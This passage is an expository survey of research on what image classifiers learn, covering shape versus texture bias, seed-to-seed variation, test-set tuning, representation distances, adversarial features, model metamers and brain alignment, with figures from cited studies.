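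The networks' reliance on local shape and texture also varied between ImageNet classes. Disrupting local shape did more damage than weakening texture in 88% of classes. Zebra, corn, spider's web and stone wall were among the classes that depended unusually little on local shape. When texture was weakened, the networks kept an average of 62% of their accuracy on all 1,000 classes, compared with 80% in the test with 16 broad categories. One likely reason is that the full task requires networks to tell apart many dog breeds, which have similar outlines but different coats, while the broader task only requires them to tell dogs from other categories, such as cars.

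In all of these tests, weakening a cue didn't remove it completely, and some of the lost accuracy may have come from the network's unfamiliarity with blurred or shuffled pictures. In a further test with photographs, the researchers weakened two cues at once. Accuracy was highest when only shape was left intact, lower with only texture, and close to chance with only colour. This agrees with the results for single cues, but the test used the same tools and so has the same weaknesses.

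### Changing the architecture and keeping the filters

The two ResNet-50 networks had the same architecture but different training. In *Quantifying and Inducing Shape Bias in CNNs via Max-Pool Dilation*, Sawada, Iwata and Okuda (2026) instead changed part of the architecture and kept most of the training. They took ResNeXt-50, a relative of ResNet-50 already trained on ImageNet, and froze its convolutional filters. They then changed its max-pooling, a step that has no weights and keeps only the largest value in each small window of activity. Increasing the "dilation" from 1 to 2 spreads the compared positions further apart, so the same number of values covers a wider area. They retrained only the final classification layer.

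The researchers tested the altered network on six small image collections. They also smoothed the images in each collection to remove fine texture but keep strong edges, then scored the collection by how similar the smoothed images were to the originals. A score near 1 means the images had little texture to remove.

| Collection | Similarity after smoothing | Accuracy, normal pooling | Accuracy, spread-out pooling |
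|---|---|---|---|
| Sketches | 0.999 | 54.5% | 53.6% |
| Silhouettes | 0.989 | 92.9% | 93.4% |
| Anime faces | 0.821 | 70.8% | 69.2% |
| Traffic signs | 0.810 | 84.7% | 86.4% |
| Textures | 0.709 | 46.6% | 42.9% |
| Dog breeds | 0.699 | 71.5% | 58.7% |

Changing only the architecture, with identical filters, reduced accuracy by 12.8 points on dog breeds and 3.7 points on textures. Architecture therefore affects which information influences the classification. Sawada and colleagues interpret the result as a shift towards shape, but the evidence for greater use of shape is weak. Accuracy rose by only 0.5 points on silhouettes and 1.7 points on traffic signs, and it fell slightly on sketches, which consist almost entirely of shape. The researchers inferred the shift from accuracy on different image collections and did not test the network with conflicting cues or with one cue removed.

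The frozen filters in later layers had adapted to normal pooling, so the change gave them input they had never been trained on. This could also explain the losses. The dog photographs come from ImageNet, where the original filters should work best, so any disruption could cause the largest losses there.

A second network in the study avoids this mismatch because it was trained on ImageNet with spread-out convolutional filters from the start. It scored 3.1 points higher than the normal network on sketches and 2.1 higher on silhouettes, but 26.5 lower on dog breeds. This is better evidence that a wider view favours shape at the expense of texture, but it does not test architecture alone, because gradient descent learned different filters to suit the wider spacing.

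## How much do people's tuning choices change the features, compared with chance?

In the outer loop, people keep whatever scores highest on held-out images, and the score depends only on the answers. If one network recognises cats by shape and another by fur colour, and both get 76% of the images right, the scores give people no reason to prefer either. Networks trained with the same recipe also differ, because each run starts from different random weights and uses the images in a different order. To show that a training setting changed the features, a researcher therefore has to show that the change is larger than the difference between two runs of the same recipe, or that it is in a consistent direction.

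### Fifty networks with one score

In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many networks that do equally well on held-out images from the same source as the training data. They trained ResNet-50 on ImageNet 50 times, changing only the random seed. They also fine-tuned BiT, a larger network pretrained on many more images, 30 times on ImageNet.

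The table gives the average accuracy and its standard deviation across networks. The damaged images come from ImageNet-C at its highest strength. ObjectNet contains photographs of familiar objects in varied settings and positions.

| Test images | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet | 75.9 ± 0.1% | 86.2 ± 0.1% |
| Pixelated | 19.7 ± 2.4% | 55.5 ± 0.8% |
| Changed contrast | 9.1 ± 0.8% | 46.2 ± 1.9% |
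| Motion blur | 10.0 ± 0.7% | 51.5 ± 0.8% |
| Changed brightness | 60.7 ± 0.3% | 72.3 ± 0.2% |
| ObjectNet | 25.9 ± 0.2% | 52.0 ± 0.5% |

The 50 ResNet-50 networks have almost the same accuracy on ordinary images, but the spread is 24 times as large on pixelated ones. If the scores on pixelated images follow a bell curve, the best of the 50 would get about 25% right and the worst about 14%. Accuracy on ordinary images barely predicted which network would do well on damaged ones, since all the correlations were compatible with zero. However, 50 networks are too few to rule out a weak correlation, and for BiT, accuracy on ordinary images was moderately correlated with accuracy on ObjectNet.

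Even the largest spread between seeds here is much smaller than the gap between the two ResNet-50 recipes in the texture debate, which kept 28% and 62% of their accuracy without local shape. The spread was measured on pixelated images and the gap on shuffled ones, but chance could explain a 34-point gap only if seeds mattered far more for shuffled images.

The ResNet-50 networks had the same score, but any two of them disagreed on 16% of ordinary images on average. They must make many of the same mistakes, because if their errors were independent, exactly one of the two would be right on 37% of images. On ObjectNet they disagreed on 51% of images, compared with 24.5% for ordinary images of the same 113 classes. Some of this increase comes from the networks' low accuracy on ObjectNet, since two networks that are both wrong can give different wrong answers.

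D'Amour and colleagues found a similar problem in ten networks that detect eye disease in photographs of the retina. The networks differed only in their seed for fine-tuning, and their performance varied more on photographs from an unfamiliar type of camera than on the standard test set. But none of these figures shows that the networks learned different features, because two networks could use the same features at slightly different strengths and still differ in accuracy on pixelated images.

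### Has tuning fitted the test images?

The outer loop could also pick up accidents of the held-out images. Researchers have compared recipes on the same ImageNet validation images for more than a decade, so a recipe might win because it suits those particular photographs. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, tested this by collecting 10,000 new photographs, following the original procedure as closely as they could. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points. The ranking of the networks hardly changed, and their accuracies followed a straight line:

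$$\text{new accuracy} = 1.11 \times \text{old accuracy} - 20.2\%.$$

By this formula, a network that scores 70% on the old photographs scores 57.5% on the new ones, and one that scores 80% scores 68.6%, so the gap between them grows from 10 points to 11.1. The later networks lost slightly less accuracy than the early ones. If tuning had fitted networks to the old photographs, the later ones should have lost more, because they followed more rounds of tuning. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were harder.

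Later work attributes much of the drop to the way researchers selected and scored the new images. In *The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking*, Anzaku, Mousavi and colleagues (2024) report that Engstrom and colleagues corrected a statistical bias in the selection, which left only 3.6 points unexplained. They also tested 315 networks, allowing for images with several correct labels, such as a desk with a keyboard and a mouse on it. For an image with three valid labels, they check the network's top three answers instead of just the first. This makes the gap between the old and new images much smaller. Multiple labels probably don't explain the whole gap, because in a hand-labelled sample that they cite, 30.0% of the old images and 34.4% of the new ones had several valid labels. Even if all the extra images counted as errors, they would account for only 4.4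 points.

Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026), in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, directly measured the effect of tuning on the test images. For each of eight network designs on CIFAR-10, they repeated a small search 30 times. Each search tried 30 random recipes and chose the best twice, once by accuracy on validation images and once by accuracy on the test images. In 48% of the searches, the two choices scored the same on the test images, nearly always because they were the same recipe. The average gain from tuning on the test images was about half the normal variation between runs, and the ranking of the designs stayed essentially the same.

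The experiment did not use ImageNet, and one search over 30 random recipes is much weaker than years of published improvements. But the re-collected test set covers those years of improvements, and the result is the same. The outer loop seems to select for real accuracy on photographs of this kind. Neither result shows which features the winning networks use.

### What comes along with accuracy

Selection can change a feature that nobody is looking at, provided the feature correlates with accuracy. Animal breeders face the same issue when they choose cows for milk yield and find that other traits change too. Suppose a set of candidate recipes varies both in accuracy and in how much the networks rely on shape, with a correlation of $r$ between the two. The best of 30 candidates is on average 2.04 standard deviations above the mean in accuracy. If the relationship is linear, its reliance on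 shape differs from the mean by an average of

$$2.04 \times r \text{ standard deviations}.$$

With $r = 0.7$, the shift is 1.4 standard deviations, larger than the remaining chance variation. With $r = 0.1$, the shift is 0.2 standard deviations, too small to distinguish from chance variation in any single search.

Random cropping shows a strong link, since it raised ResNet-50's accuracy while weakening its preference for shape. The link is weaker for the ResNet-50 networks on pixelated images, because choosing the most accurate seed leaves performance on those images mostly to luck. A consistent shift can build up over the years because new projects usually reuse the most successful earlier training recipe, but the effect of a single seed disappears unless someone reuses the trained weights.

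### A distance between two representations

Comparing the effect of changing the training recipe with that of changing the random seed requires a measure of how much two networks differ internally. In *How Data Augmentation Shapes Neural Representations*, He, Williams and Harvey (2026) treat a layer's activity as a cloud of points, one for each image. Individual units can't be compared between networks, because one network may represent whiskers with a single unit and another with a mixture of forty. The method therefore moves both clouds to the same centre, scales them to the same overall size, and rotates or reflects one to fit the other as closely as possible.

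Let $Z_1$ and $Z_2$ be the two tables of activity after centring and scaling, with one row per image, and let $O$ be any rotation or reflection. The distance is then the angle

$$\rho = \arccos\Big(\max_{O}\;\mathrm{Tr}\big(Z_2^{\top} Z_1 O\big)\Big).$$

It is zero if the clouds have the same shape, and it can't exceed 90 degrees.

For instance, a layer with two units might place four images at the corners of a square. Rotating the square or doubling its size gives a distance of 0 from the original. Stretching it into a rectangle twice as wide as it is high gives 18 degrees. Swapping two neighbouring images and leaving the others in place gives 60 degrees, because no rotation can undo the swap. The measure is therefore quite sensitive to which images a network treats as similar.

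### Paths away from the unaugmented network

He and colleagues trained several ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10, each with a different amount of random noise in the training images, then recorded their responses to 10,000 clean test images. As the noise increased, the representation moved along a smooth path. This path was visible only after the rotation step, even though all the networks had started from the same seed. A linear model could also use a network's activity on clean images to estimate how much noise was in its training images. In a version that varied two settings and limited the noise to a square patch, the representations formed an orderly surface instead of a path.

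To compare this movement with chance, they trained ResNet-18 and a small vision transformer with three random seeds each. They measured how far apart the last hidden layers were in networks trained with and without the noisy patches, using the same seed. They also measured this distance between networks with different seeds and the same augmentation. With weak noise, the two distances were about equal. Above a noise level of around 0.2, the augmentation changed the representation more than a new seed did.

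The paths looked similar for all three seeds, so the augmentation seems to move the network in a repeatable direction, despite the equal distances. The large distance at low noise probably arises because any change to the training images alters the early updates. He and colleagues cite research in which tiny early disturbances led to quite different final weights. A slight change in augmentation may therefore combine a small, consistent shift with an effect close to that of a new random run.

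Different augmentations moved the representation in different directions. Across eight kinds, including rotation, greyscale and random cropping, the angles between paths ranged from about 60 to 81 degrees. In a space with around a million dimensions, two random directions are almost exactly at right angles, so even 81 degrees suggests the paths have something in common. Averaging the predictions of networks trained with two kinds of augmentation tended to improve accuracy more when the angle between their paths was larger.

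Most of these runs used CIFAR-10, and ImageNet appears only in a supplementary test that fine-tuned a pretrained ResNet-18. The threshold of 0.2 may be quite different for large photographs. The distance also doesn't show which features changed. He and colleagues looked for clues in the images that moved most when 3% of the training images were greyscale. In an early layer, these images tended to have bright backgrounds or diagonal edges, but in the last hidden layer they had no obvious pattern.

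### How much of the starting point survives

The training recipe also affects how much the random starting weights matter. In *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?*, Das, Beneventano and colleagues (2026) trained a small ResNet on CIFAR-10 and varied the overall scale of its starting weights. With SGD at a low learning rate, every network fitted at least 99.5% of the training images, but test accuracy ranged from 85.0% with the smallest starting weights to 58.6% with the largest. Training for 5,000 epochs instead of 300 left this gap almost unchanged.

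A well-tuned SGD recipe with momentum, weight decay, augmentation and a higher learning rate reduced the range to zero and reached 94.2% accuracy. Adam and Muon reduced the range to about 4 points even at the low learning rate. The poor results with large starting weights resemble lazy training, where the hidden features hardly change, but Das and colleagues measured accuracy and weight size, not features.

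Even if a training recipe removes the effect of the starting weights' size, different random seeds can still produce different networks. The 50 copies of ResNet-50, for example, differed on pixelated images.

### Smoother units in CLIP

Tuning can include changing the arithmetic inside each unit. In *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks*, Chang, Wang and Sun (2025) started from CLIP's ResNet-50 image network and replaced each ReLU with a version in which a setting called $\beta$ controls how rounded the corner is. At $\beta = 1$ the unit is an ordinary ReLU, and at $\beta = 0.6$ an input of zero produces 0.14 instead of 0. They then fine-tuned the network on CIFAR-10.

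To find out which kind of detail affected the classifier's answers, they split images into low, middle and high frequency bands, which range from broad patterns to fine detail. They gradually changed one band of an image towards the same band of an image from another class and left the other bands unchanged. Sensitivity is how much the class score changes relative to the size of the change in that band.

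| $\beta$ | Sensitivity to broad waves | Sensitivity to fine waves | Ratio | CIFAR-10 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 3.28 | 2.06 | 1.59 | 96.0% |
| 0.9 | 3.26 | 1.62 | 2.01 | 96.2% |
| 0.8 | 3.25 | 1.45 | 2.24 | 96.4% |
| 0.7 | 3.26 | 1.36 | 2.39 | 96.7% |
| 0.6 | 3.22 | 1.33 | 2.42 | 96.6% |

The ratio rises because the network becomes less sensitive to fine detail, while its sensitivity to broad waves hardly changes. The trend was less regular in ResNet-101, the deeper version, where the ratio went from 0.57 to 0.64, down to 0.58, and then up to 1.34.

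When $\beta$ was lowered from 1 to 0.7, accuracy on ordinary images rose by 0.7 points, but accuracy under a standard attack, which searches for small pixel changes that make the network fail, fell from 41.2% to 26.6%. Someone who looked only at ordinary accuracy would choose the smoother network, with $\beta = 0.7$, and not notice that it was easier to fool.

The best setting also depended on the images. On CIFAR-10 and two newer test sets modelled on it, average accuracy was highest at $\beta = 0.7$. On iWildCam, a collection of wildlife photographs from automatic cameras, the best setting was 0.9. Chang and colleagues suggest that the tiny CIFAR-10 images contain little useful fine detail, while the wildlife photographs contain more. For ResNet-50, though, the iWildCam score was 36.6 at 0.9 and 36.5 at 0.8, a difference that a new training seed could easily reverse. Both scores were better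 than ordinary ReLU's 34.9.

### Changing the loss or the labels

Engineers can also change the loss function, which defines what counts as an error. Kornblith, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Why Do Better Loss Functions Lead to Less Transferable Features?*, trained networks on ImageNet with several loss functions and penalties. Many of these gave higher ImageNet accuracy than the standard loss. But when the researchers froze the networks and fitted new linear classifiers to other image collections, the features from the standard loss worked better.

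The representations differed mainly in the last few layers. The losses with higher ImageNet accuracy grouped images of the same class more tightly relative to other classes. This tighter grouping helps with the original categories but can remove differences within a class, such as in a dog's posture or surroundings, that a new task needs. When the researchers fine-tuned the whole network on the new task, the choice of loss had little effect. The loss therefore makes a real difference to the features, but further training can largely undo it.

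The labels themselves are another choice. Someone who wants to separate animals from vehicles can train on those two classes, or train on tabby cats, beagles, vans and so on and add up the probabilities afterwards. Pirovano, in *How Data Organization Shapes Neural Network Learning*, a doctoral thesis, shows that the loss for detailed labels splits into two parts. For a photograph of a tabby cat,

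$$-\ln p_{\text{tabby}} = -\ln P_{\text{animal}} \;-\; \ln\frac{p_{\text{tabby}}}{P_{\text{animal}}}.$$

If the network gives "tabby" a probability of 0.6 and all animals together 0.9, the total loss of 0.51 consists of 0.11 for the broad class and 0.41 for the choice among animals (figures are rounded). When an easy cue such as a green background is enough to identify the broad class, the first part produces almost no gradient, but the second still does. Detailed labels might therefore reduce gradient starvation by leaving an error that the easy cue can't remove.

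Whether detailed labels help depends on how the classes are grouped. Pirovano divided eight kinds of clothing, shoes and bags into two groups of four in all 35 possible ways. Detailed labels improved accuracy on the two-group task by up to 3.5 points when the grouping was hard, and made little or no difference when it was easy. On CIFAR-10, they never helped separate cats and dogs from cars and trucks. They consistently helped when the groups were cats with trucks and dogs with cars, because the network then has to tell cats from dogs anyway.

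Detailed labels helped most when the network had many parameters and few training images. With more data, they could reduce accuracy. These networks had only one hidden layer, and Pirovano compared their accuracies, which gives only indirect evidence about their features. Pirovano also cites a larger study on ImageNet photographs of dogs and cats, in which networks trained with detailed labels on 40% of the data outperformed networks trained with the two broad labels on all of it.

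### Finding the feature that changed

A distance or an accuracy gap shows that two recipes produce different networks, but not whether the networks differ in their use of fur, backgrounds or something else. Dorneles, Garcia and Carbonera (2025), in *An Approach Based on Class Activation Maps*, compare maps of the image regions that most influence each network's predictions. From experiments on CIFAR-10, they suggest that augmentations affect these maps differently, though they acknowledge that clear-cut answers are hard to get. The maps also can't separate two features in the same place, such as the shape of an ear and its fur.

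In *ModelDiff*, Shah, Park and colleagues (2023) instead compare recipes by the training images that influence each prediction. For each recipe, they train many networks on random subsets of the training data. Then, for each test image, they fit a linear formula that predicts a network's output from which training images it saw. The formula gives each training image a weight, which is large if including that image strongly raises the score of the correct class.

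Suppose the test image shows a spider, and only two training images matter, one of a spider on a web and one of a spider on a leaf. Under recipe A their weights are 0.6 and 0.8, and under recipe B they are 0 and 1. The method takes A's weights and subtracts the part that points in the same direction as B's, which is (0, 0.8). This leaves (0.6, 0), so the web image has an influence under A that it lacks under B.

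*ModelDiff* then looks for leftover patterns that many test images share. A person inspects the training images with the largest weights, guesses the feature (such as spider webs) and tests the guess by adding that feature to other photographs. If the addition changes the predictions of networks from one recipe much more than those from the other, the guess was good. In one comparison, standard augmentation made networks rely more on webs to recognise spiders.

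The last step is an intervention, so it tests reliance directly. Because the weights come from many training runs, the effect of any one random seed mostly averages out. However, the method needs a very large number of runs for each recipe, and a person has to recognise the pattern, so a difference that nobody can put into words could go unnoticed.

### Do separately trained networks end up alike?

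There is a strong case that all these differences are minor. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) argues that as networks get better, their representations converge because they all model the same world. To measure similarity, the paper finds an image's nearest neighbours in each of two representations and counts how many appear in both. Vision networks that did well on a wide range of tasks were more similar to each other than weaker ones were. The paper also reports growing similarity between vision networks and language models, but the score reached only 0.16 on a scale where 1 means identical neighbours.

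In *Universal dimensions of visual representation* (2025), Chen and Bonner found that networks share a set of dimensions despite having different architectures and training tasks. They took a large number of dimensions from these networks and scored each one by how well the other networks' activity could predict it.

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) criticises the way researchers measure convergence, because wider and deeper networks can get higher similarity scores for reasons unrelated to what they have learned. It corrects for this by shuffling which images are matched with each other and measuring the score that arises by chance. After the correction, most of the apparent convergence in the overall shape of representations disappeared, but agreement about which images are neighbours remained.

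Some convergence would be unsurprising even without a theory about modelling the world. A linear network learns the strongest patterns in its training data first, and any two networks trained on photographs have the same strong patterns to learn. The 50 copies of ResNet-50 also made many of the same mistakes, which is hard to explain unless they share much of what they compute.

But two representations can be nearly identical by these measures and still differ in a feature that matters. If two networks share components that make up 99% of their variance and the remaining 1% is unrelated, He and colleagues' distance between them is only about 8 degrees. That 1% could include a watermark detector that only one of the networks has, and the detector could determine that network's answer if its weight in the last layer is large enough.

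Both positions could therefore be right. Networks may agree on the strong patterns that organise most photographs, while seeds and recipes determine which weaker features they add and how heavily their answers depend on each one. Training networks on ImageNet with ten recipes and ten seeds per recipe, then removing one cue at a time from the test images, would measure both influences on the same scale. If seeds mattered most, networks from the same recipe would differ about as much as networks from different recipes.

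## Do the learned features match what people see, and can people understand them?

A network can give the same answer as a person for a different reason, and it may rely on a pattern that people can't see or describe. Researchers therefore test separately whether the answers agree, whether they depend on the same evidence in the image, and whether a person can tell what a feature responds to. A good result on one of these tests is weak evidence about the others.

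### The same answers

Networks' answers have become more like people's. *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology* (Linsley, Feng and Serre, 2025) compared hundreds of classifiers with people on a version of ImageNet that accepts several correct labels per image. The accuracy of 111 networks, about 30%, was within the margin of error for people, and four networks did better.

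A person and a network can agree often simply because both are accurate. If each is right on 90% of images and their mistakes are unrelated, they are both right or both wrong on 82% of them. It is therefore more informative to compare which images they get wrong. Linsley and colleagues cite several studies in which networks' mistakes became more like people's as accuracy rose. *Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream* (2024) also found that agreement with human behaviour kept improving as networks and training sets grew.

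### Evidence that people can't see

Some patterns in photographs predict the label but are invisible to people. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, describe them with two definitions. Take a task with two classes, labelled $y = +1$ and $y = -1$. A feature $f$ is useful if it correlates with the label, and robustly useful if it still does after the most harmful small change $\delta$ to each image:

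$$\mathbb{E}\big[y\,f(x)\big] > 0, \qquad \mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\delta}\; y\,f(x+\delta)\Big] > 0.$$

Ordinary training rewards usefulness only, so it has no reason to avoid a feature that meets the first condition and fails the second.

Such a feature can be very accurate. Suppose each of the 150,528 numbers in a photograph is slightly higher on average in cat images and slightly lower in other images, by 1% of its random variation, and that the numbers vary independently. One number identifies the class 50.4% of the time, but the sum of all of them identifies it more than 99.9% of the time. Shifting every number by 2% of its variation, which nobody would notice, reverses the evidence. (Neighbouring pixels in real photographs are not independent, so adding them up helps less than this.)

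Ilyas and colleagues tested whether real photographs contain such features. They changed each training image imperceptibly so that a standard network assigned it to a new class, then used that class as the label. To a person, the images look mislabelled. The researchers trained new networks on these images alone and tested them on ordinary photographs with correct labels.

| Training images | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on a reduced version of ImageNet |
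|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered, with a random new label for each image | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered, with the same wrong label for a whole class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The last row is the most convincing. If every dog has the label "cat", a network that learns what dogs look like will classify real dogs as cats and score close to zero. Random guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10, so a network that scores 43.7% must have learned something else from the altered images that also holds in real photographs.

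Different architectures seem to learn some of the same patterns that people cannot see. The better an architecture learned from images altered to mislead ResNet-50, the more often alterations that worked on ResNet-50 also misled ordinary networks of that architecture.

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) disputes how much these patterns mean. They were useful for training with class labels but much less useful for three methods that learn without labels, so the paper regards them as shortcuts specific to one kind of training. Classifiers trained with labels can still use them to classify new photographs.

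People may also be able to see some of the patterns. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), a philosophical discussion, describes an experiment in which people looked at images that mislead networks and guessed which label a computer would give. They did well above chance on most of the images. This result may not extend to changes too small to see. The paper suggests that people miss those because they lack either the visual acuity or the ability to combine fine detail spread over a whole image.

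### Images that are equal for a network

A network can also ignore differences that are obvious to people. Vision scientists call two physically different stimuli metamers if an observer can't tell them apart. For example, a screen can mix red and green light to look the same as pure yellow light. In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) made metamers for networks. They started with random noise and adjusted the pixels until one layer's activity closely matched its response to a real photograph.

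Every classifier has metamers, which are different images that produce the same activity in the network. ResNet-50 reduces the 150,528 numbers in an image to 2,048, so a huge number of images must produce the same final activity. This is desirable when the images show one cat in different positions, because the class should stay the same. Feather and colleagues asked whether people would also put a network's metamers in the same class.

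In tests of ten vision networks, 21 or 22 people sorted the metamers from each set of five networks into 16 categories. People recognised metamers from early layers, which still looked like the original photographs. Recognition fell with depth and was close to chance at the last stages, where many of the images looked like noise. The networks still classified the metamers as they did the originals.

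Networks trained without class labels gave similar results. Training on stylised images, which makes networks prefer shape to texture, did not make the metamers easier to recognise, so the texture preference can't be the whole explanation.

Other networks mostly failed to recognise these images too. Across 219 combinations of network and layer, people's accuracy on a network's metamers closely followed the average accuracy of other networks on the same images. Each network therefore ignores its own set of differences between images, whereas the predictive patterns that people cannot see are partly shared between networks.

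### What robustness training changes

Adversarial training reduces both mismatches. It discourages a network from using fragile features, because a small harmful change to an image can make them indicate the wrong label. In the example with faint brightness differences, the network would have to give up a cue that is more than 99.9% accurate on unaltered images, which is why making a network robust can reduce its accuracy. Ilyas and colleagues also built a training set that mostly contained features used by an adversarially trained network. Ordinary training on this set produced a fairly robust classifier, so the fragility depends on the images as well as the training method.

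Feather and colleagues found that every adversarially trained network they tested had more recognisable metamers than its standard version. Training with random changes of the same size did not have this effect. People still recognised metamers from the adversarially trained networks' late layers less well than natural images.

More robust networks did not reliably have more recognisable metamers. Among 25 adversarially trained networks, the correlation between the two was 0.31 and not statistically significant. Two modified versions of AlexNet were about equally robust, but the one that smoothed its activity before reducing the resolution had much more recognisable metamers than the one with a first stage modelled on V1. An adversarial example is a pair of images that people consider the same but the network treats as different, and an unrecognisable metamer is the opposite, a pair that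 the network treats as the same but people see as different.

People may have strange metamers of their own, which nobody can generate without detailed access to a brain. Feather and colleagues reply that simple changes to a network removed many of its strange metamers, so a recognition system doesn't need to have them. But passing the test would prove little, because a network that merely copied its input would have perfectly recognisable metamers and couldn't classify anything.

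### Similarity without class names

Class labels distinguish dogs from fish but don't indicate that both are animals. The loss $-\ln p_y$ contains only the probability of the correct class, so mistaking a dog for a fish gives the same loss as mistaking it for a teapot with the same confidence. *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues, 2024) compared how people and networks judge similarity. People picked the odd one out of three images. For a network, the researchers found the two images with the most similar representations and counted the third as the odd one out.

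When the three images came from broadly different categories, a ViT-B trained on class labels matched the majority human choice in 36.1% of cases, compared with 33.3% for guessing. DINOv2 matched it in 57.4% of cases, and people agreed with one another in 61.9%. The classifiers trained on labels did much better when two images belonged to one class and the third to another, which is close to what they were trained to do. Some of them exceeded the human agreement rate on this task, which was 89.2%.

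Muttenthaler and colleagues then corrected the networks. They fitted a linear transformation to a large pretrained network so that its similarities agreed better with human judgements of object photographs. They used this "teacher" to label many ImageNet triplets, then fine-tuned other networks to imitate it. On broad categories, the corrected networks matched people's majority choice in 65.7% to 68.6% of cases. These rates could exceed the agreement between individuals because a majority choice varies less than one person's answer.

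The correction also changed which images were close together in the representation. An ordinary ViT-B placed lizards near some plants and fruit with similar colours, textures or backgrounds. After the correction, it placed them near other animals. The corrected networks were also more uncertain about triplets that took people longer to decide.

Agreement is expected after this training, but the networks also improved on other tasks. With a single labelled example per class, accuracy rose in 32 of 40 combinations of network and image collection. On photographs chosen because networks tend to misclassify them, accuracy rose by up to 9.5 points. A linear transformation was enough to turn the pretrained network into a good teacher, so much of the information about broad categories must already have been in that network, but other differences between images outweighed it.

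### Do better classifiers predict the visual cortex better?

To compare a network with the brain, researchers usually fit a linear formula that predicts brain responses from the network's activity, then test it on new images. For years, better classifiers gave better predictions, but Linsley and colleagues argue that this trend has reversed. In recordings from monkeys' inferotemporal cortex (IT), a late stage of visual processing, the best predictions improved until networks reached about 70% accuracy on ImageNet, then got worse as accuracy rose further. At their peak, the predictions explained roughly half of the variation in the neurons' responses.

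A second set of recordings showed the same reversal. EVA-02, a 2023 network that is more accurate than people on the multi-label version of ImageNet, predicted the neurons' responses only about as well as MobileNetV3 from 2019.

In a third comparison, people marked the parts of images they considered important for recognition, and researchers compared these marks with the pixels that most affected each network's answer. Agreement peaked with an adversarially trained ResNet-50, which captured about half of the variation in people's marks, and then fell among more accurate networks. Linsley and colleagues suggest that newer networks increasingly use cues such as backgrounds and watermarks.

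*Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream* reports that larger networks and especially more training data improved the match with the brain at first, mainly in higher visual areas. The match then levelled off rather than declining, while agreement with human behaviour kept rising. This may be compatible with the decline that Linsley and colleagues found. They traced the best-matching networks at each level of accuracy across a decade of changing designs, so the decline could come from something about newer networks other than size. They found that neither size, architecture nor training data explained the differences among the more accurate networks.

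The scores may be poor at separating good models from bad ones. *Only Brains Align with Brains* (2026) found that very different networks matched scans of the human visual cortex about equally well. With linear prediction, the best networks predicted the scans as well as or better than another person's brain did in almost every area. If scores have reached a ceiling, that could explain why they level off, but not why they decline. *Beyond Prediction Accuracy* (2026) points out that an overall score doesn't show which dimensions of the brain's response a network predicts, so a network can score well despite a mismatch.

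Linear prediction also has the same limitation as a linear probe. A good score shows that the network contains information like that in the cortex, but not that the network relies on that information. People couldn't recognise metamers from the late layers of three networks that Feather and colleagues tested, even though those networks had ranked first, second and fourth on a brain-prediction benchmark.

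Linsley and colleagues provided stronger evidence by changing what networks rely on. They trained networks to base their answers on the regions that people had marked, and the networks also became better at predicting the activity of IT neurons. Modern networks can therefore become more brain-like, but training for accuracy alone doesn't seem to make them so any more.

### Swapping phase inside a network

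Ricci and colleagues illustrated that when an image combines the amplitudes of a snake photograph with the phases of a bird photograph, people recognise the bird. In *The Importance of Phase in Neural Representations*, Yıldırım (2026) repeated this swap inside four image classifiers, using 2,488 pairs of photographs from different classes.

The meaning of "phase" depends on the network. PRISM2D, a small experimental network, computes with complex numbers, which have a size and an angle, and the swap exchanges the angles. ViT-B and ResNet-50 use ordinary numbers, so the main test exchanges only their signs. For example, if one image produces the activity (2.0, −1.0, 0.5) and another produces (−0.3, −2.0, 1.0), combining the first image's sizes with the second's signs gives (−2.0, −1.0, 0.5).

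After a swap in the last block, ViT-B predicted the class of the image that supplied the signs in 91% of cases, and ResNet-50 did so in 88%. The figure was about 75% for PRISM2D and for GFNet, a network that filters images by frequency. Replacing each image's sizes with averages over many images hardly reduced accuracy, except in ResNet-50. Randomising the phases reduced it to about 2%, close to the 1% expected from guessing.

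In ResNet-50, swapping signs worked only before a ReLU, because ReLU leaves no negative numbers. Swapping them there changes which units the ReLU switches off, so the result suggests that the predicted class depends more on which units are active than on how active they are. It does not suggest that the network represents the positions of waves or edges. Yıldırım proposes that the results help explain why some networks rely more on texture and others more on shape, but acknowledges that for signs the connection is only a loose analogy.

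The closest comparison with people is the original swap on pixels. PRISM2D and GFNet classified the mixed images according to the image that supplied the phases only about 14% of the time. This result does not support the idea that these networks share the human preference for phase. However, the study did not test people, and the mixed images look very unlike the training photographs.

### Can people tell what a feature is?

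A feature could match human vision poorly and still be easy to describe. Many earlier studies used a forced choice to test whether people could understand a feature. Participants saw images that strongly activated the feature and images that barely activated it, then chose which of two new images also activated it strongly.

Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) found in *Capability ≠ Interpretability* that people can score above chance on this test without understanding the feature. They replaced the strongly activating images with ones from the middle of the ranking, which contain almost no information about the feature. Accuracy should have fallen to chance (50%), but it was 60.0% for ResNet-50 and 53.6% for ViT-B/32. Participants could still use the weakly activating images to rule out an answer. If those images all show corn, for example, the feature is probably not a corn detector.

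This changes an earlier comparison in which ResNet-50 scored 83% and ViT-B/32 scored 80%. ResNet-50 is 23 points above its baseline and ViT-B/32 is about 26 above its own, so Colin and colleagues conclude that the ranking reverses. However, ResNet-50's higher baseline left it less room to improve. It achieved 57.5% of the possible improvement, compared with 56.9% for ViT-B/32, which is practically a tie. The control shows convincingly that the old scores aren't comparable, but it doesn't show which network is easier to understand.

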